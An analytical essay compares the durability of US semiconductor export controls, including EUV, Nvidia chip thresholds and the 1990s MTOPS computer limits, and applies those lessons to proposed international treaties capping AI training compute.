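In August 2018 Huawei introduced a phone chip of the 7-nanometer generation within weeks of Apple, and TSMC made the chips for both. In 2020 American controls cut Huawei off from TSMC. SMIC makes 7-nanometer chips by exposing some layers several times with older machines, which is slower and causes more defects. In December 2025 Allen still described SMIC as stuck at 7 nanometers. David Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, says Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best and credits US and allied controls for much of the gap. Nobody knows what SMIC would have made with the newer EUV machines, but every leading chipmaker now uses them for its best products.

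### The limits side by side

| Limit | Measure | Legal form | Who bore the cost | How long it held | How it changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | type of light source | Dutch refusal to license, under US pressure | ASML, which had other buyers | about seven years so far | not loosened |
| 2022 chip rule | TPP and link speed | published BIS rule | Nvidia, briefly | one year, on paper | BIS tightened it after Nvidia designed around it |
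| 2023 thresholds, for Blackwell | TPP and performance density | published BIS rule | Nvidia, which had other buyers | three years so far | not loosened, but smugglers and renters got around it |
| 2023 thresholds, for the H200 | TPP and performance density | published BIS rule | Nvidia, with a large unsold stock | 27 months | case-by-case review, with a 25% duty |
| AI Diffusion Rule | total TPP per country | published BIS rule | Nvidia, cloud companies, capped countries | never enforced | dropped, later repealed |
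| H20 restriction | memory and link bandwidth | is-informed letter | Nvidia, with few other buyers | four months | BIS granted licenses |
| Affiliates Rule | 50% ownership | published BIS rule | blacklisted companies and their suppliers | six weeks | suspended in a trade truce |
| H200 conditions | TPP, memory bandwidth, share of US sales | published BIS rule | Nvidia and its Chinese buyers | almost 11 months so far | unchanged |
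| Remote access limit | 12 million TPP for Chinese users | published BIS rule | foreign data centers and Chinese renters | under three weeks so far | new |

Legal form explains little about which limits held. Seven of the nine are published BIS rules, and they range from one that nobody enforced to one that has stood for three years. The EUV limit depends on the Dutch government's refusal to issue a license, which it could reverse in a day. None of the nine is a statute, so the table can't show whether limits set by Congress would last longer.

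Whether a limit holds seems to depend more on whether the seller can sell its goods elsewhere than on how much it stands to lose. The usual argument is that a company facing large losses will fight harder than a public whose members each gain a little, which should have made ASML, as the only seller, the hardest case. Allen argues that the world's demand for chips determines its demand for machines, so equipment that China can't buy goes to factories in other countries. ASML's finance chief told investors the same in July 2024. Nvidia could also sell the H100 elsewhere in 2023, and Blackwell later, but not the H20 or, by late 2025, its unsold H200s. The H20 and H200 are the two chips the government released.

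Unsold stock doesn't explain all of the loosening. Both companies and foreign governments opposed the AI Diffusion Rule, and the Affiliates Rule fell because China could withhold rare earths.

A good fit between the measure and the risk also helped the EUV limit. No commercial lithography machine works at a wavelength between 13.5 and 193 nanometers, so ASML had no machine just under the limit to sell. Chip performance varies continuously, so Nvidia could keep designing chips that fell just under the limit. The 2022 chip rule's poor fit didn't lead officials to loosen it, but it left the rule with little effect.

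The EUV limit depended on an ally because the Dutch government licenses the exports. An American president who wanted to trade EUV machines for rare earths would have to persuade the Dutch, but can release an Nvidia chip alone. This is probably the best single explanation of why the EUV limit held while limits on some Nvidia chips did not, though the EUV case can't settle it. ASML also had other customers, and the limit followed a clear technical line, so it is impossible to tell from this case which of the three factors was necessary. The US refusal to allow Blackwell sales has also lasted three years without depending on any ally.

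### The computer limits of the 1990s

The United States had set a numerical limit on computing power before, for much the same reasons. In the 1990s officials measured a computer's speed in MTOPS, millions of theoretical operations per second, and required a license to export any computer above a set limit. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a Congressional Research Service study, traces that limit from 1992. From 1996 the government sorted countries into four tiers, with China, Russia, India and Pakistan in the third. The figures below are the limits for civilian buyers in China and Russia. Military buyers faced a lower limit from 1996 until August 2000.

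| Announced or in force | License needed above (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| 1996 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The limit rose 974-fold in ten years, doubling about once a year. Some increase was unavoidable, because nobody wanted to require export licenses for home computers, and by 2004 a new desktop ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, 30 to 60 times the 1992 limit.

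The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, examined the increases in the limit several times and was not convinced that officials had raised it only as far as ordinary machines required.

The administration based the 1996 increase on a Stanford University study that called computers up to 4,000 or 5,000 MTOPS "uncontrollable" and predicted the same for 7,000 by 1997. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) found no empirical evidence for that conclusion. The Stanford researchers had also been unable to assess what countries such as China could do with the machines, and the Defense Department had made no threat assessment of its own. Export licenses for computers fell from 395 in fiscal 1995 to 42 in 1997, and sellers now had to judge for themselves whether a buyer was civilian. Seventeen computers illegally reached a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory,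 and an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty and paid an $8.5 million fine.

Congress responded in the defense bill for fiscal 1998, so this case is a rare test of what a statute can do. Sellers had to notify the Commerce Department before exporting a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to China and similar countries. The president had to wait six months before raising that threshold. Any increase also required a report to Congress on whether foreign companies sold comparable machines, what military uses the machines had, and how those uses would affect American security.

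Presidents raised the licensing limit five more times between July 1999 and January 2002. GAO repeatedly found that their reports did not cover what the law required, but the increases took effect because Congress had required an explanation without keeping the power to reject a bad one. The legal requirement for controls lasted longer than any of the limits set under it. In January 2001 President Clinton said he favored ending computer export controls but left them in place because the law required them, and in May 2003 the House rejected a repeal by 217 votes to 207.

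The 2002 increase is the best documented. The Computer Coalition for Responsible Exports, an industry group, had asked for it in a letter. The administration told Congress that servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors, which came close to 190,000 MTOPS, would be widely available by early 2002, and it named ten companies. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) reports that auditors contacted all ten and found that only Unisys made such a server. Defense officials told the auditors that the level was "driven by the market" and by what the administration thought it could control.

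Industry representatives had also told officials that China was the key long-term market and that foreign rivals would take it if the limit stayed. Huang made the same argument about the H20 more than 20 years later. In 2002 there was little sign of such rivals. Japan, the other leading exporter, had sold no machines of this class to China, Russia or India in 2001. American companies had applied for 16 licenses at or above 85,000 MTOPS that year, and the government had approved 15, so the limit was hardly keeping them out of the market. The new limit was also high enough that 98% of the Pentagon's computing needs fell at or below it.

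Allies could not keep the American threshold low either. When the United States raised its threshold under a supercomputer agreement with Japan to 2,000 MTOPS in 1993, Japan protested and raised its own only to 1,500. In 2002 the United States moved alone to 190,000, while the other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary group of 33 countries that coordinates controls on goods with military uses, were still using 28,000. Both examples fit the explanation of the EUV limit. An ally can keep a technology from a rival if the ally makes it, but has much less control over what American companies sell.

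### Why officials gave up the measure

MTOPS measured one machine at a time, but by the late 1990s engineers could link many ordinary ones. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) reported that people had built clusters from readily available parts that reached about 70,000 MTOPS, when the limit was 28,000. Government experts and industry representatives agreed that the measure was outdated and invalid. It also did not account for new processor designs, or for how quickly a computer fetched data from memory and passed it between processors. Critics of TPP made the same complaint about memory, citing the H20.

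The clustering argument was partly overstated. Experts told GAO that a homemade cluster was harder to run than to build, because operators had to do by hand what a manufacturer's software did automatically. A Defense Department analysis in 2001 concluded that clusters did not match a single high-performance machine. Even so, three expert reviews in 2000 and 2001 called for abandoning MTOPS.

The Wassenaar members agreed on a replacement in December 2005, and officials adopted it in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006). Adjusted peak performance counts only 64-bit arithmetic, which scientific simulations use. According to Tom's Hardware's *'Clarified' US sanctions do not impact Nvidia RTX 4090D 'Dragon'*, the formula then multiplies the peak speed by 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to many numbers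 at once, and by 0.3 for other processors. The limit was 0.75 trillion weighted operations a second:

0.75 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 0.83 trillion a second for vector machines

0.75 ÷ 0.3 = 2.5 trillion a second for the rest

This measure fit the risk better because it was stricter on the special-order supercomputers that weapons designers wanted than on clusters of ordinary parts. But the new limit was also looser. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that of 29 computers the government had licensed with extensive conditions since 2002, 28 could now go to countries such as China and Russia without a license. By 2011 officials were raising the new limit too, according to *Export Controls for High Performance Computers*, a trade newsletter from Visual Compliance.

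### From a limit on machines to a limit on training

Several researchers want governments to limit AI development itself, usually by capping training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to build a model. Existing laws use compute thresholds only to trigger duties. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) describes two such thresholds, 10^25 operations in the European Union's AI Act and 10^26 in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, less than 15 months after Biden signed it.

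Proposals for an actual ban differ widely on where to set the cap. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements. Four set a strict cap, one at 10^24 operations, one at 10^25 and two at 10^27. The highest cap is a thousand times the lowest, about the same factor by which the computer limit rose between 1992 and 2002.

The most detailed draft agreement comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California organization whose researchers believe that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone if companies built it with current methods. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that the United States and China lead a coalition that bans training above 10^24 operations and monitors training above 10^22. The ban would have covered DeepSeek's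 R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train. The agreement would also prohibit anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips outside a monitored facility.

A cap like this would age, as the chip thresholds did. Cheaper computing would lead companies to ask for a higher number, while better training methods would give a cautious government reason to lower it. Scher and colleagues assume that the operations needed for a given ability fall threefold a year. At that rate, the time until an ability that takes 10^24 operations today needs only 10^22 is:

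ln 100 ÷ ln 3 ≈ 4.2 years

Sixteen H100s perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic. At that peak speed, they need two years for 10^24 operations but a week for 10^22. In a little over four years, then, an unmonitored cluster could do in a week what the treaty now bans.

Algorithms may not keep improving at that pace under a cap. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) presents evidence that the biggest efficiency gains, such as the move to the transformer design behind current language models, came mostly at large scale. If so, limits on compute would also slow the discovery of better methods, and a treaty's cap would stay effective for longer. But the evidence comes from years when the largest training runs kept growing, so it can't show how much researchers would improve algorithms if the size of runs were capped.

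### The case for pessimism

Although Barnett helped draft the treaty, he is more pessimistic about the numbers in *The Closing Window* (2026). He cites estimates of algorithmic progress that range from threefold to 60-fold a year. At the top of that range, the four years shrink to about 13 months. He also expects smuggling and legal sales to spread untracked chips until governments can't find enough of them. He expects AI companies to lobby against any restraint, because their leaders rose by believing in the technology and stand to gain enormously from it.

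The chip record supports him on lobbying, but the sides would be different for a cap on training. Nvidia and Anthropic opposed each other on chip controls, whereas a cap would put them on the same side, along with OpenAI, Google and Meta. The group of firms wanting a looser limit would then be much richer than it was in 2025, and few companies would have a commercial reason to defend the limit.

Training compute is also an incomplete measure, just as MTOPS left out clusters and TPP left out memory. *Beyond Training* (2026) reviews the existing legal thresholds and finds that all of them count training and none counts inference. It cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos on four ways to build a leading model while staying under a training threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model that someone has already trained, or using much more computing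 power when the model answers. Barnett replies that dangerous amounts of inference might need large clusters, which inspectors would already be watching. That is less reassuring once a dangerous model exists, because training may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running a copy takes only a few.

One reason for pessimism is that support for limits depends on beliefs about AI progress. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right*, from February 2026, traced the 2023 thresholds and the Diffusion Rule to the idea that whoever reached superintelligence first would gain a permanent advantage. It argued that the case for strict controls was weaker because AI progress seemed to have hit a wall. Progress since then has gone against that premise, but opponents of any cap on AI could make the same argument after a year of slow visible progress. A cap that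 works could itself cause such a year by slowing the progress that made people want it.

### Where the analogy breaks

People who reject the comparison argue that the chip controls were one-sided, while a cap on AI training could be mutual. The controls cost American companies sales and gave China a strong reason to get around them. Under a mutual cap, each government would give up large training runs in return for its rival doing the same. Nvidia's best argument against the controls was that Huawei would supply the chips Nvidia couldn't. AI developers can similarly argue that China will train whatever models Americans don't, but a cap that both sides can check would answer that argument.

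Verification has been the weakest part of chip controls. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the controls depend on someone being able to verify who uses a chip after the sale, notice when it moves through a third country, and stop buyers from renting equivalent power or combining weaker chips, but the controls provide none of these abilities. Verification was no better in the 1990s. In 2002, more than 700 checks on American computers exported to China were overdue, and the Chinese government set the inspection schedule. China had little to gain from letting inspectors in, but under the draft treaty it would also get inspectors in American data centers.

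Barnett points to START, the nuclear arms treaties under which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections despite deep distrust. He doesn't think today's leaders would agree to the same for AI, though they might if they feared a catastrophe. He also considers it an unsolved problem to verify that a trained model has been deleted, because anyone could have kept a copy, whereas inspectors can count missiles and watch crews cut them up. This is why he and Scher and colleagues want to prevent anyone from training dangerous models.

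A mutual cap would also change who can loosen the limit. Under the draft treaty, the United States and China form an executive council. Any new decision needs both countries' agreement, and either can veto decisions by the treaty's technical staff. An American president who wanted to raise the cap after lobbying by a chief executive would need Beijing's consent. The EUV limit also depends on a second government, the Netherlands, though here the second government would be a rival. Either country could still leave the treaty. The United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 on one president's decision, but that treaty had lasted 30 years by then, far longer than any limit in the table.

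*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which proposes building enforcement of agreed rules into AI chips, treats BIS's definition of an AI chip in the export controls as a proof of concept that an imperfect threshold can still be workable. It accepts that any given ability will get cheaper, but argues that governments need only govern the moving frontier, because those with the most computing power can use stronger AI to defend against weaker systems.

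For a decade, the limits on computer exports rose as the frontier advanced. This preserved an American lead, but it didn't stop other countries from buying a computer good enough to design a fighter. According to an often-repeated account that McLoughlin and Fergusson relate, designers of the F-22, then America's most advanced fighter, used a Cray supercomputer of 958 MTOPS. The 2002 limit was about 200 times that. For AI, the argument for raising limits this way holds only if defenses improve as fast as access spreads, and Scher and colleagues think biological weapons may be a case where they don't.

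People also disagree about whether one-sided chip controls bring a mutual limit closer. On the Effective Altruism Forum, alesziegler argues that they reduce China's incentive for restraint, because Beijing gets treated partly as a pariah whatever it does. The opposing view is that China would agree to a pause only if it were losing the race, so selling it chips first would remove its reason to sign. Beijing's conduct in 2025 gives some support to both views. It escalated by restricting rare earths in response to American controls, then bargained by trading those restrictions for the suspension of the Affiliates Rule. However, the two governments agreed to stop enforcing limits, which is easier than agreeing to keep one.

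### Answers by design

Others accept that any cap will come under pressure to loosen and try to write the agreement with that in mind. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, asks under what conditions governments should raise the cap. He surveyed eight arrangements, including the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, and found that none specifies conditions for ending it entirely. He expects companies with money at stake to work hard to meet any such condition, whether or not the danger has passed. Something close to this happened in 2002, when the condition for raising the computer limit was, in practice, "widely available." No law defined the term, and the industry supplied the evidence.

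A fixed end date is easier to verify, but developers who expect the cap to lapse can spend the time preparing, and its opponents know when to lobby. Finke recommends a fixed first period, with a right to withdraw in extraordinary circumstances. During that period, a new organization set up at the start would work out the conditions for safe development. He suggests four months' notice for withdrawal, about the shortest time anyone has taken to build a leading data center, so that the other parties could respond if a country outside the agreement caught up.

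Better technical advice is a common suggestion for improving chip controls. Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard, High Fence* recommends a standing advisory process, regular updates, and a sliding scale that would allow sales below the frontier. The history of the 1990s limits suggests that advice can only do so much. GAO asked for an expert panel in 2000, the Commerce Department convened one in 2004, and the panel produced a better formula. Officials then set the limit that freed 28 of the 29 licensed machines. Experts can explain what a number measures, but officials still have to make the political choice of how much risk to accept.

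Scher and colleagues would keep a numerical limit from becoming outdated by also restricting research that makes training more efficient. They admit that this is controversial and normally a bad idea, but argue that without it governments would eventually have to monitor home computers. They would also let companies keep running existing models, which would benefit the public and could help the limit last. The chip record suggests that a limit is easier to keep when the companies it restricts have another use for what they own, and data centers that can't train a larger model could still sell answers from current ones. Investors who paid for those data centers expecting much better models would still lose money.

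The veto in the draft treaty lets either government block a lower cap as well as a higher one. This is a flaw, because an unchanged cap gets weaker each year as algorithms improve. A treaty could instead lower the cap on a fixed schedule unless both governments agreed to stop.

Barnett's advice for the present is more modest. He wants governments to put location tracking on new chips, offer small customers cloud access instead of chips, and above all keep chipmaking concentrated, so that inspectors would have few factories to watch. At a minimum, he would keep chipmaking equipment out of countries unlikely to accept inspection. If China could build its own EUV lithography machines, a later cap on training would depend on having inspectors inside Chinese chip factories from its first day.
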